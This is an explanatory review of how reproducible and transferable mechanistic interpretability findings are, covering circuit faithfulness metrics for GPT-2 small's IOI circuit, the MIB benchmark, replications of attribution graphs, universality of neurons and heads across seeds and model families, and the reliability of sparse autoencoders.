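Wang and colleagues' 87% is the circuit's average logit difference, 3.10, divided by the full model's, 3.56. They ablated whole heads, which leaves every connection between the remaining heads intact, including some that aren't in their circuit diagram, such as a direct one from the previous token heads to the name movers. Miller and colleagues therefore ablated every edge missing from the diagram. The average rose to nearly 150%, according to their companion post, also called *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. If the full model's logit difference is 3.56, the circuit's is about 5.3. A circuit that favors "Mary" so much more than the model does is a worse copy of it, presumably because it leaves out something that normally weakens the preference.

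Several smaller choices also changed the score. It fell when Miller and colleagues replaced the averages with activations from individual sentences, or when they ablated at every token instead of only those specified in the circuit. It rose as they averaged over more sentences. About four sentences were enough to reproduce the published 87%, fewer than one would expect. The post suggests this is because the official code divides the requested number of sentences among the templates, apparently by mistake.

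A circuit's faithfulness score also depends on whether one averages across sentences before or after calculating the percentage. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the circuit is 100% faithful by Wang and colleagues' calculation. Calculating the percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Miller and colleagues found that this second method gave substantially higher scores for IOI. It can also give absurd scores when the full model's logit difference is close to zero, because it divides by that difference. If the full model's difference is 0.02 and the circuit's is 2, the circuit is 10,000% faithful, and some of the real sentences scored above that.

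Pythia studies have the same problem. Earlier research had found a circuit in the 2.8-billion-parameter model that recalls which of three sports a famous athlete plays. The circuit's accuracy dropped to zero when Miller and colleagues used activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport instead of averages. Replacing everything with averages leaves the model with a one-in-three chance of being right, whereas the second prompt's activations push it toward a wrong answer. This doesn't refute the original study, which aimed to locate where the recall happens, not to find a whole circuit.

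Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Zero ablation removes even the information that the sentence calls for a name, so the circuit has to determine that as well as the right name. Mean ablation over similar sentences keeps this information, so the circuit only has to pick the right name. In the discussion below the post, a reader objected that there is a correct ablation once the question is clear enough. The reply was that the researchers had been trying to make this same point. The reader also noted that averages over ordinary web text should work about as well as zeros, so "mean ablation" is ambiguous too unless the researcher specifies the text.

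This is less damaging than the paper's title suggests. Anyone who repeats Wang and colleagues' procedure on GPT-2 small should get about 87%. But researchers can't conclude from the 89.5% for greater-than that the greater-than circuit is slightly better, because Hanna and colleagues used different replacement values and compared probabilities instead of scores.

An average can also hide sentences on which the circuit fails. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for the inputs on which published circuits differ most from the full model. They found that the IOI circuit behaved differently from the model even on some ordinary IOI sentences.

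### Fixing the rest of the experiment

Mueller and colleagues tried to solve this problem with the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which sets these choices in advance. It supplies the prompts, pairs each one with fixed alternatives for patching, and scores every circuit by the same formula. It covers IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions, in GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Researchers can submit their methods to a public leaderboard, which uses test prompts they haven't seen. For IOI, these contain new names and objects. GPT-2 small is useful only for IOI, since its accuracy on the other three tasks is 10% or less.

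The benchmark's version of faithfulness is

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where m is the logit difference, C the circuit, N the full model and ∅ the model with everything ablated. Subtracting m(∅) gives zero a fixed meaning, but it also means that scores on this scale aren't comparable with earlier ones. If ablating everything gave a logit difference of −3.56, for example, Wang and colleagues' 3.10 would count as 94% instead of 87%.

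Mueller and colleagues also wanted to compare methods without favoring any one size of circuit. They calculate f for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them, and measure the area between the resulting curve and a perfect 1. Zero is the best possible result. They also trained a separate model to perform IOI with a circuit they had chosen themselves, so that they could check directly whether a method finds the right edges. Some of the IOI results were:

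| Method | GPT-2 small (lower is better) | Qwen2.5 0.5B (lower is better) | Known circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Patching every edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Gradient estimate, values from paired prompts | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| Gradient estimate, average values | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| Gradient estimate in several steps, values from paired prompts | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.71 |

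Patching every edge was narrowly the best method on GPT-2 small, but it did badly on Qwen and worse than chance on the known circuit, even though it should be the most accurate because it measures effects that the other methods only estimate. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples because the method is slow. The method also tests edges one at a time, which may not predict what happens when several are missing. A researcher who tested only on GPT-2 small would have seen little difference between this method and the two gradient methods that used paired prompts.

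The standard procedure also gives some methods an advantage. On GPT-2 small, the simple gradient estimate did far better with values from paired prompts than with averages. Mueller and colleagues had expected this, because the benchmark uses paired prompts to evaluate circuits. But on the known circuit, averages did slightly better. Leaderboard scores are comparable, but they partly measure how closely a method's choices match the benchmark's.

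In a second track, researchers have to find where a model represents an intermediate quantity, such as the carried 1 in an addition. The initial tests for IOI directly reused earlier findings about the same model, looking only at heads that Wang and colleagues had identified in GPT-2 small. Mueller and colleagues also tested Gemma Scope's SAEs by using them to locate the answer to science questions in Gemma 2 2B. Swapping the chosen latents between prompts had the predicted effect 70% of the time, averaged over layers, compared with 82% for swapping the model's own neurons.

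*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that the organizers of that workshop competition adopted the benchmark for both tracks, so other groups have used it.

### Whether the circuit is unique

Even with a fixed procedure, several circuits may fit about equally well. Wang and colleagues found one with half as many heads that was more faithful than their official version. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, from 2024, proposes statistical tests for the properties an ideal circuit should have. Of the published circuits it examined, one for induction passed two of the three strictest tests, and one for completing Python documentation passed the test for having no unnecessary parts. Removing 20% of the edges from two of the circuits had little effect on how well they approximated the model. A circuit can therefore score well on faithfulness even if many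 of its edges are unnecessary.

The circuit that a method finds also depends on the sample of prompts. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) proposes treating the circuit as a statistical estimate with a variance. It analyzes the variance of the stepwise gradient method that did best overall in Mueller and colleagues' tests. Two groups that use different samples of IOI sentences should expect somewhat different lists of heads from the same weights, even if neither has made a mistake.

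The paper also warns that interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations of untrained networks. Conmy and colleagues had tested for something like this by scrambling a small model's weights and running their three methods on it. All three matched the trained model's predictions much better than the scrambled model's, which suggests that they detect something real. However, subnetwork probing and head importance scoring still had some success on the scrambled model, so they seem more likely than the third method to find circuits that don't exist.

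### Rebuilding attribution graphs on open models

Outside groups could not repeat the first attribution-graph experiments on the same weights because they had no access to the models. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed the method at Anthropic, using an 18-layer model and then Claude 3.5 Haiku. Other researchers could only rebuild the method and try it on other models. In August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and two other organizations described three such efforts. Participants in an Anthropic fellowship program wrote Circuit-Tracer, EleutherAI wrote its own library, and the interpretability company Goodfire built a version for internal use.

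Many of the original findings reappeared. Given the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", Gemma 2 2B first activated latents for Texas and then latents that promote "Austin". It also had a shortcut straight from Dallas to Austin. This supports the claim that the method works on other models, but the evidence isn't fully independent, because the method's inventors helped write the review and their organization sponsored one of the three implementations.

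Goodfire instead applied the new method to an old result, the greater-than task in GPT-2 small. The weights and the task were the same as in Hanna and colleagues' study, so any difference in results had to come from the method or the choice of prompts. For "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", Goodfire's graph contained a latent that was active only when the start year ended in a number close to 11. It lowered the scores of numbers below 11 and raised those of larger ones. Other latents favored large numbers regardless of the start year. Another promoted even numbers in response to odd ones, which doesn't help with this task.

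This account is more piecemeal than Hanna and colleagues'. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* counts the experiment as a successful replication of the method, but also as a hint that such tools may break a computation into different parts. Hanna and colleagues could not tell whether the model has a general notion of order or a memorized table. The narrow latents suggest a table, but Lindsey and colleagues think the narrowness probably comes from how transcoders are trained. They report a similar case with addition, where other researchers had found that models represent numbers along a kind of helix and add them using trigonometry, while attribution graphs contain latents that resemble lookup-table entries. A graph also describes only one prompt, and Goodfire noted that combining graphs from many prompts might give a more general account.

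Software settings can distort such comparisons too. GPT-2 produces unusually large activations at the first token of any text, which interfered with the scores that Lindsey and colleagues used to compare transcoders. They put an end-of-text marker before every prompt and left it out of the graph. Adding the marker doesn't affect how well GPT-2 predicts text, so another group could easily omit the step without noticing and get different scores from the same model.

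### The same mice in three laboratories

Mouse researchers have found that using the same strains doesn't guarantee the same results. In 1999, Crabbe, Wahlsten and Dudek tested the behavior of the same strains of mice in three laboratories, using matched equipment and protocols. Strain accounted for 30 to 80% of the variation, according to *Gene-environment interaction in programming hippocampal plasticity*, and several known differences between strains reappeared. But results also differed systematically between laboratories, and on some tests the size of the genetic effect depended on the laboratory. Crabbe and colleagues warned that experiments on mutant mice might give results "idiosyncratic to a particular laboratory". The findings started a debate about whether standardization was useful at all, according to *Role of Environment and Experimenter in Reproducibility of Behavioral Studies*.

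The problem affects some measurements more than others. *Toward a Mouse Neuroethology in the Laboratory Environment* cites work in which the difference between mouse strains varied by laboratory in a maze test but not in tests of movement or preference for alcohol. In a later study across six laboratories, *Effect of Population Heterogenization on the Reproducibility of Mouse Behavior*, one strain adopted a stretched posture more often than another in Giessen but less often in Munich. For most measures, only the size of the difference between strains changed.

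The neuroethology study found that the type of cage alone could change both the behavior and the brain anatomy of mice, probably because the cages differed in ventilation and therefore in smell. A laboratory can't change a copy of GPT-2 small in this way, so if two studies of it disagree, the cause must be in the prompts, the code or the scoring. Researchers can't raise the same mouse again in a different cage, but a third group can look for the cause of the disagreement by rerunning the same network and changing one choice at a time. Miller and colleagues did this with the IOI circuit.

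Crabbe and colleagues standardized both their mice and, as far as they could, their experiment. The seven circuit studies that Miller and colleagues reviewed standardized at most the model, and they did not all use the same one. Circuit researchers had an easier problem than mouse researchers but had done less about it, at least until benchmarks like MIB.

A mouse strain's name can also be misleading. *Inactive but awake behaviour as indicating a depression-like state in mice* reports a difference between two common strains opposite to an earlier finding. It suggests that this is unsurprising because the mice came from a breeder's French site rather than its North American one. The closest parallel among the three releases is Pythia, since EleutherAI replaced its models' weights in early 2023 but kept their names.

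The mouse paper also mentions a proposal to vary strains or substrains deliberately within an experiment to see which results hold up. Miller and colleagues ask only for an exact description of the procedure and for worst-case results alongside the average. But deliberate variation would take far less time with GPT-2 small than with mice, since a researcher can test one circuit with several kinds of ablation in an afternoon and report the whole range of scores.

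## Do findings from these models hold in other models?

Whether a finding about GPT-2 small holds in another model depends partly on how much of the finding must reappear there. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley et al., 2024) distinguishes several levels at which two networks can be alike, from giving the same answers to having the same specialized parts. Three levels matter most for circuits. Two models share an algorithm if they go through the same steps, such as detecting the repeated name and then copying the other one. They share a type of component if, for example, both have name mover heads, even if the number and location of these heads differ. They share an individual component if a particular head or neuron in one model has a close counterpart in the other.

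### Other prompts, same weights

The mildest test keeps the same model and changes only the sentence. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) inserted "Mary was happy" into the IOI sentence, between the trip to the store and John giving a drink. Both names now occur twice, so a model that discards every repeated name has none left to output. In a second variant, Mary's name appears three times. They measured the average logit difference over 200 sentences of each kind, in both the full model and Wang and colleagues' circuit, and then looked for a new circuit for each variant.

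| Sentence | Full model | Original circuit | New circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IOI | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| "Mary" twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

GPT-2 small does worse on the new sentences, but when "Mary" occurs twice, it still gives "Mary" about eight times the probability of "John". The model therefore can't be relying on the simple procedure alone. The original circuit outperforms the model it is meant to explain, and its faithfulness is 259% when "Mary" occurs three times.

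This happens because researchers test the circuit by ablating every route outside it, including the routes from the second "Mary" to the duplicate token heads. The circuit can then detect only the repetition of "John", so it always suppresses "John", which happens to give the correct answer. In the full model, S-inhibition head 8.6 attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary", but in the circuit it attends more than twice as much to "John" as to "Mary". Nainani and colleagues call this "S2 Hacking", after S2, the second mention of the subject. It did not appear on ordinary IOI sentences because they repeat only one name.

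When Nainani and colleagues repeated the path patching on the new sentences, they found that the circuit used the same 26 heads. It kept the original 110 connections and added ten for the second "Mary" and another ten for the third. They also found a clue to how the model chooses between two repeated names. Head 2.2, a previous token head, responds mostly to whichever name came first, and the model does better when that name is Mary.

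They conclude that the circuit generalizes "surprisingly well". That is fair for the heads, but a researcher who used the original circuit to predict GPT-2 small's behavior on these sentences would have been badly wrong. The new circuits are also less faithful (77% and 79%) than the original was on its own task (90%).

In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested more kinds of variation by writing seven versions of IOI, including some with three people instead of two and some with a passive verb. They used a gradient method to find a circuit for each version, keeping the top 5% of the model's connections, and tested each circuit on related versions. In GPT-2 small, six of the seven pairs of circuits transferred in only one direction, and one pair in neither. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B did only slightly better, with one and two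 pairs respectively that transferred in both directions. But circuits for continuing a repeated pattern transferred in both directions every time in all three models.

These results are compatible with those of Nainani and colleagues. A circuit for a harder sentence may contain everything needed for an easier one plus some extra connections, and would then transfer in only one direction. Rai and colleagues also counted any shortfall larger than sampling noise as a failure, so a pair could fail without being very different.

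In their other, more worrying experiment, they gave the search method a mixture of two tasks in Llama 3.1 8B: addition, and remembering which object is in which box. The addition circuit scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on the boxes, and the box circuit scored 0.60 on the boxes and 0.12 on addition. A single circuit found from the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes. If a circuit can be faithful to both tasks while containing two separate mechanisms, then the IOI circuit, which Wang and colleagues derived from 15 templates, might also combine several mechanisms.

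*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) compares two IOI templates whose circuits in a Pythia model differ only slightly. One template repeats the word "to", as in "While Jack and Lewis were commuting to the station, Jack gave a stack to". On that template, head 4.5, which detects the repeated name, also responds to the repeated "to", and a second head passes this signal on.

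Some heads keep their roles even when the task changes. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) studied how GPT-2 medium, the next size up, performs IOI and answers questions about the colors of objects on a table. Of the 32 most important heads, 25 were common to both circuits. In both tasks, earlier heads direct later heads' attention to the word to copy. The overlap depends on the tasks, though. A footnote in the paper reports essentially no overlap between IOI and greater-than in GPT-2 small. This slightly understates the overlap, since induction heads 5.5 and 6.9 belong to both published circuits.

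### Other seeds, same design

Gurnee and colleagues reasoned that a new random seed is the smallest change one can make to a model. If two models that differ only in seed have little in common, models that differ in other ways should have even less. They studied individual feed-forward neurons in GPT-2 models that Stanford researchers had trained from scratch, with five seeds for each of the two smallest sizes.

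For each neuron in one model, they searched the other four for the neuron whose activity was most strongly correlated with it over 100 million tokens. With tens of thousands of candidates, the best match will look fairly good even by chance. They therefore ran the same search on random mixtures of neurons, and calculated

excess correlation = average of (best match among real neurons − best match among random mixtures),

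averaged over the other four models. If a neuron's best matches average 0.75 and its best random matches average 0.2, the excess is 0.55. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess was above 0.5, a threshold they admit is arbitrary.

Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in a GPT-2 medium model, about 1.3%, counted as universal. The share was 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT-2 small. "Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models" suggests that larger models may have fewer universal neurons, but size can't fully explain the difference, because Pythia-160M has as many layers as GPT-2 small and vectors of the same length. If GPT-2 small is unusual, researchers' reliance on it may make neurons look more universal than they are.

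The measure is also strict. If one model uses a single neuron for a concept that another spreads over five, the neuron doesn't count as shared, even though both models represent the concept. Gurnee and colleagues take the result as evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most behavior.

Most of the neurons that passed were easy to interpret. For 18 of the 26 letters of the English alphabet, a universal neuron responded to the letter and, more weakly, to tokens beginning with it. Others responded to a comma just before the current token, or to medical text. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five GPT-2 models through training and found that over 80% of universal neurons remained universal at later stages. Ablating universal neurons raised a model's loss significantly, which suggests that they contribute to its predictions.

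Types of neuron were more widely shared across models than individual neurons were. In all five GPT-2 medium models, neurons that raise the scores of a group of related tokens, such as years, became more common after the middle layers. Near the final layer, they were outnumbered by neurons that lower such scores. Gurnee and colleagues found much the same pattern in five Pythia models of 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

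There is less evidence on attention heads. *Same behavior, different mechanism* searched for the fewest heads sufficient for IOI in the five small Stanford models and in OpenAI's original. At a threshold of 0.95 on its measure, a few heads were enough in every model, two or three in each Stanford model and four in the original (though the figure of four depends on which heads the search considered). The original differs from the Stanford models in training data as well as seed, since it was trained on WebText and they were trained on OpenWebText.

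Models can share an algorithm without sharing the parts that implement it, as an experiment with much simpler networks illustrates. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* trained three one-layer transformers to predict a sequence of four symbols in which each symbol depends only on the one before. The weights of the three networks had almost nothing in common. In each network, three directions out of 64 were enough for the task, but these directions were nearly perpendicular to those in the other networks. After a suitable change of coordinates, the activity along them had correlations of about 0.99 across networks. A description of one network's algorithm would therefore have applied to the others, even though a description of its individual weights would not.

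### Fifty small Pythias

The Stanford models cover two sizes of one design. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) extended Pythia's controlled design by training its five smallest sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, nine more times each with new random seeds. With the original runs, this makes ten models per size, each with the usual 154 checkpoints. Every new seed changes both the starting weights and the order of the training text, so a difference between two runs could come from either.

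Average scores were stable, but answers to particular questions were much less so. Van der Wal and colleagues compared each model's answers on multiple-choice tests with those of the original run, using Cohen's κ:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

By the end of training, κ was about 0.5. If two models would agree on 25% of questions by chance, a κ of 0.5 means they agree on 62.5%, so two models with the same accuracy can give different answers to more than a third of the questions.

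The timing of learning was more consistent. In nearly all the runs, accuracy and the amount of grammatical information in the model's activations began to rise around step 1,000, which is also when Tigges and colleagues saw induction heads appear. The timing stayed the same in the new runs, which used different text orders, so the order shared by the original suite is less likely to explain it. However, van der Wal and colleagues didn't look for circuits.

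In two of the ten 410-million-parameter Pythia runs, the loss jumped during training and test scores dropped. If EleutherAI had released only one of these two runs in 2023, researchers might have spent years studying an abnormal model without knowing it. OpenAI released a single run of GPT-2 small, so researchers studying it had no other runs to compare it with until Stanford trained some.

Researchers have begun to use the new seeds to check their findings. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) studied attention heads that may help with ambiguous words in Pythia-14M and Pythia-410M, then repeated the analysis on the nine other versions of Pythia-14M. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) did the same for heads that attend to the previous token. These heads emerged at roughly the same checkpoints in every seed, but their positions in the network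 matched less well, so again findings about a type of head hold more widely than findings about a head at a specific position.

### Successor heads across model families

The clearest case of a component type that recurs in other families comes from Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*. The project grew out of work on GPT-2 small. Rhys Gould first found these heads there and in Pythia-1.4B, and George Ogden then found them in larger models. Their criterion uses only the weights, so anyone can apply it to a new model. For a token t, such as "Monday", they compute

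scores = W_U W_OV MLP₀(W_E t).

W_E turns the token into a vector, and MLP₀ is the model's first feed-forward network. W_OV gives what the head would add to the residual stream if it attended only to that token, and W_U converts this into scores for the next token. The head passes if "Tuesday" scores higher than every other day. A head counts as a successor head if it passes for more than half of a set of numbers, days, months, letters and similar tokens.

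Gould and colleagues found such heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. They studied the strongest one in Pythia-1.4B, head 12.0, more closely. An SAE trained on the head's inputs had latents for the last digit of a number. One latent was active for 2, 32 and 172, for instance, and its direction was also present in "February" and "second". When the researchers subtracted the direction for 5 from "fifth" and added the one for 7, the head favored "eighth", as it would have for "seventh". They report similar number representations in other models, so the heads seem to work in partly similar ways as well as having the same effect.

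This evidence is limited, partly because a head counts as a successor head even if it fails on almost half the tokens. Editing the last digit often worked for numbers and months but not for days or letters. The head in Pythia-1.4B also completes acronyms, and only 38% of its benefit on ordinary text came from cases of succession. Gould and colleagues claim only a "weak form of universality", which seems right.

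### Looking for the IOI circuit in larger models

The IOI circuit has been harder to trace in other models. According to *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores*, researchers have traced it head by head in GPT-2 small and medium, but the same methods have not worked on larger models. Tigges and colleagues did find the circuit's main links in Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, so the claim about larger models is too strong unless "larger" means much larger than GPT-2 medium. Nobody seems to have listed the circuit's heads in a model of 7 billion parameters or more as completely as the original 26 were listed for GPT-2 small.

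*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) looked for the same types of attention pattern in Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B and OLMoE, a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token. Its main warning is that a head may attend to the words a name mover should attend to even when the task doesn't depend on that head. The paper left GPT-2 small out of the comparison because the model supposedly can't do IOI, preferring the right name to the wrong one only 57% of the time. Wang and colleagues got 99.3% on the same kind of comparison. The prompts or the code must have differed considerably, because a stricter definition of success can't explain a gap that size.

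Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, compared Pythia with Qwen2.5, which uses a newer kind of attention. In Pythia and GPT-2, every head computes its own keys, which determine how much attention each token receives, and its own values, the information that the head copies. In grouped-query attention, several heads share one set of keys and values, which saves memory. For three tasks, Venkatesh ablated heads one after another, most important first, and counted how many it took to destroy 80% of the model's performance:

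| Task | Pythia 160M, 1.4B, 6.9B | Qwen2.5 0.5B, 1.5B, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Repeated patterns | over 20, 22, 28 | 2, 6, 6 |
| Facts known to the whole family | 135, 50, 93 | 1, 1, 1 |

For facts, the paper's text gives eight instead of one for the smallest Qwen model. Venkatesh concludes that attention design matters more than size, and that large modern models may be easier to interpret than researchers have assumed.

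That conclusion goes beyond the evidence. In the two larger Qwen models, the decisive head for both IOI and facts is in the first layer. A first-layer head at the end of the sentence can't select the right name to copy, because no earlier layer has passed on the information that "John" is repeated. These heads more likely do something the whole model needs, so ablating them would harm performance on almost any task. To rule out general damage, Venkatesh ablated a random head in a middle layer, but another first-layer head would have been a better control. Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in their training data and tokenizers, as Venkatesh acknowledges, so the design of the attention heads may not be the cause.

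A second comparison, in *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), suggests the opposite about how much single heads matter. Intervening on one head changed up to 43–63% of answers in models with ordinary attention but no more than 20% in those with grouped-query attention. The two comparisons used different tasks and measures, so neither result refutes the other. But both suggest that researchers shouldn't assume a circuit will have the same shape in a newer model design.

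The same paper proposes that findings about how models process their input, such as induction heads, should carry over to other designs, and that findings about reasoning in late layers probably won't. It bases this on a comparison of models' activations using centered kernel alignment, a similarity score that is 1 when two sets of vectors match apart from rotation and scale. The similarity was 0.875 before the layers where models settle on an answer and 0.274 afterward.

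Low similarity between whole vectors is suggestive, but a small part of them could still work the same way. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* found such a part for IOI in three sizes of GPT-2 and in Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 32B. Each model had one small set of directions at the second "John", about a quarter to halfway through the layers, and another at the end of the sentence, 72–88% of the way through the layers. Together they made up less than 5% of the available dimensions. Keeping only these directions preserved the model's choice of name almost perfectly, and reversing them at either place made the model choose the wrong name.

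On its own, this agreement isn't very surprising, because the task dictates much of it. A model can't detect the repetition before the second "John", and it has to choose a name at the last token. The stronger evidence concerns the link between the two places. The paper fitted a matrix A so that

state at the end ≈ its average + A × (state at the second "John" − its average).

It then translated one model's matrix into another model's coordinates and used the result to predict how the second model's final state would change if the repeated name changed. The translated matrix explained 60% of the change on average, compared with 77% for the second model's own matrix and 0% when the translation was scrambled.

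For subject-verb agreement, the paper found a single direction in each model that distinguishes singular from plural. With the prompt "The key next to the cabinets", reversing this direction lowered the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75. Sentences' positions along the direction correlated at 0.92 to 0.97 between the GPT-2 models and at 0.62 to 0.94 between model families. The paper is a preprint by one author, and it would be good for another group to repeat the work, but it is still the best evidence that an algorithm first described in GPT-2 small also exists in a model about 250 times as large.

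### What small base models cannot show

A finding can only transfer if the small model has the behavior. Rai and colleagues left GPT-2 small out of their tests of addition and of objects in boxes because it isn't accurate enough. Even the larger PolyPythias did no better than chance on four of the eight accuracy tests that van der Wal and colleagues used, including one on logical reasoning. In all PolyPythias sizes below 410 million parameters, scores also fell later in training, an effect that earlier researchers had attributed to small models' short vectors.

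GPT-2 and Pythia are base models, so they are of little use for studying how a model follows instructions or refuses requests. Long reasoning is also difficult to explain with circuits, because a circuit explains one next token, but a model that reasons at length generates hundreds or thousands of tokens that become part of its input. An agent also receives results from the tools it calls. Even a perfect account of each step might not explain why the model pursued one plan and dropped another.

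In 2026, researchers who study circuits are using a wide range of models, but the tasks have changed much less:

| Study (2026) | Models | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* | GPT-2 small | IOI |
| *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* | Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B, OLMoE | IOI |
| Venkatesh | Pythia and Qwen2.5, up to 7B | IOI, repeated patterns, facts |
| Rai and colleagues | GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B | IOI, repeated patterns, addition, objects in boxes |
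| *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* | GPT-2 (three sizes), Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 32B | IOI, subject-verb agreement |

Rai and colleagues used instruction-tuned versions of Llama and Qwen, but their tasks don't require the models to follow instructions. Such comparisons can show whether a large model does simple things in the same way as a small one, but they don't cover behaviors that only the large model has.

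To study behaviors such as refusal and tool use, researchers have mostly turned to the instruction-tuned Gemma models and to Qwen. Chopra's study of fine-tuning included refusals and tool calls in Gemma 3 1B, and other researchers used the Gemma Scope 2 transcoders to study whether a model can report on its own activations. A model that learns to make tool calls from 50 examples is still very different from an agent that works on a task for hours.

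### How good a guide are the small models?

It is reasonable to doubt that findings from these models hold in others. The review *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that frontier models differ so much in training data and design that researchers should analyze each one separately instead of looking for universal mechanisms. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) argues that researchers often cherry-pick by analyzing single attention heads without first showing that they are representative. Both criticisms apply to a list of name mover heads in GPT-2 small, such as "9.6, 9.9 and 10.0".

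The case for small models is stronger when the claim is more general. Successor heads also appear in Llama 2, and the two-step structure of IOI also appears in Qwen2.5 32B. But neither is a current large model, since Meta released Llama 2 in 2023 and Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in 2024. Whether these findings hold in the frontier systems of 2026 remains an open question. Where the weights are private, only the company that holds them can test this.

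Methods have transferred between models more readily than particular circuits have. Venkatesh cites a 2023 study of Chinchilla, Google DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model, in which the standard techniques for locating components still worked, although the researchers only partly understood what those components represented. Methods have also transferred from larger models to smaller ones. Researchers first built attribution graphs for Anthropic's private models, then recovered similar steps in Gemma 2 2B. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* developed its account of ablation using a fact-checking task on four models roughly a hundred times the size of GPT-2 small, then tested it on GPT-2 small's IOI circuit.

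## Do the released autoencoders reveal the model or the way they were trained?

Because so many groups download the same Gemma Scope SAEs, a flaw in one SAE can mislead many researchers. Suppose two groups study different behaviors in Gemma 2 2B, and both find that a latent for plural nouns matters. If each group had trained its own SAE, their agreement would be good evidence that the model represents plural nouns. But if both used the same SAE, the latent could be an accident of one training run, and both studies would contain the same error.

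At least one published result may partly reflect how the autoencoders were trained. Balagansky and colleagues (2024) reported that they had successfully matched latents between Gemma Scope SAEs for neighboring layers. But in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) say Google DeepMind's interpretability team told them that every SAE in the collection started from the same random seed. Starting from the same random numbers may make SAEs more alike, and Paulo and Belrose think the good matches probably depend on this.

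### SAEs for networks that have learned nothing

Even a network with random weights maps "keys" and "lamps" to different vectors. An SAE trained on that network could therefore have a clean latent for "keys", although the network has learned nothing about keys.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the residual stream of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They also trained SAEs on several versions of each model with some or all of its training removed. In one version, they replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread as the originals. In another, they kept the trained token vectors and randomized everything else. A third was EleutherAI's checkpoint from before the first training step. As a control, they gave the trained model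 a new random vector each time a token occurred, so two occurrences of "keys" had different vectors.

They then scored the latents by a common automated method. For each of 100 latents per SAE, the language model Llama 3.1 70B read passages that activated the latent and wrote a description of it. The model then used the description to judge whether the tokens marked in a passage were the ones that activated the latent. The score is the probability that it rates a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

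In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained network and the random ones overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The trained and random scores were further apart in the smallest models. The SAEs' reconstruction accuracy didn't clearly separate trained from random networks either. These SAEs were trained on only 100 million tokens, far fewer than the Gemma Scope SAEs were, but Heap and colleagues got similar results in a smaller set of experiments with a billion tokens.

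A simple extra measure did separate them. For each latent, Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy

H = −Σ p log p,

where p is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on a particular token. H is zero for a latent that is active only on "keys", and rises as the activation spreads over more tokens. In the trained models, H increased from layer to layer, which is what one would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In the random networks it tended to be lower and did not rise in this way.

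So the SAEs did pick up something the models had learned, but the standard score did not measure it. Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in a trained network than in a random one. Their result means that a good description score is not evidence that a latent reflects learned computation. Latents for single words are the easiest to describe and the most likely to turn up in a random network.

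### Two seeds, two sets of latents

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs that differed only in their random seed. Each had 32,768 latents and was trained on the output of the same feed-forward network in Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens of the Pile in the same order.

Latents have no natural order, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity, once for the encoder directions and once for the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it got the same partner both times, each with a similarity of at least 0.7. 42% of the latents met this standard. For a feed-forward network in Llama 3 8B, with SAEs of about 131,000 latents, the figure was 30%. When they trained nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

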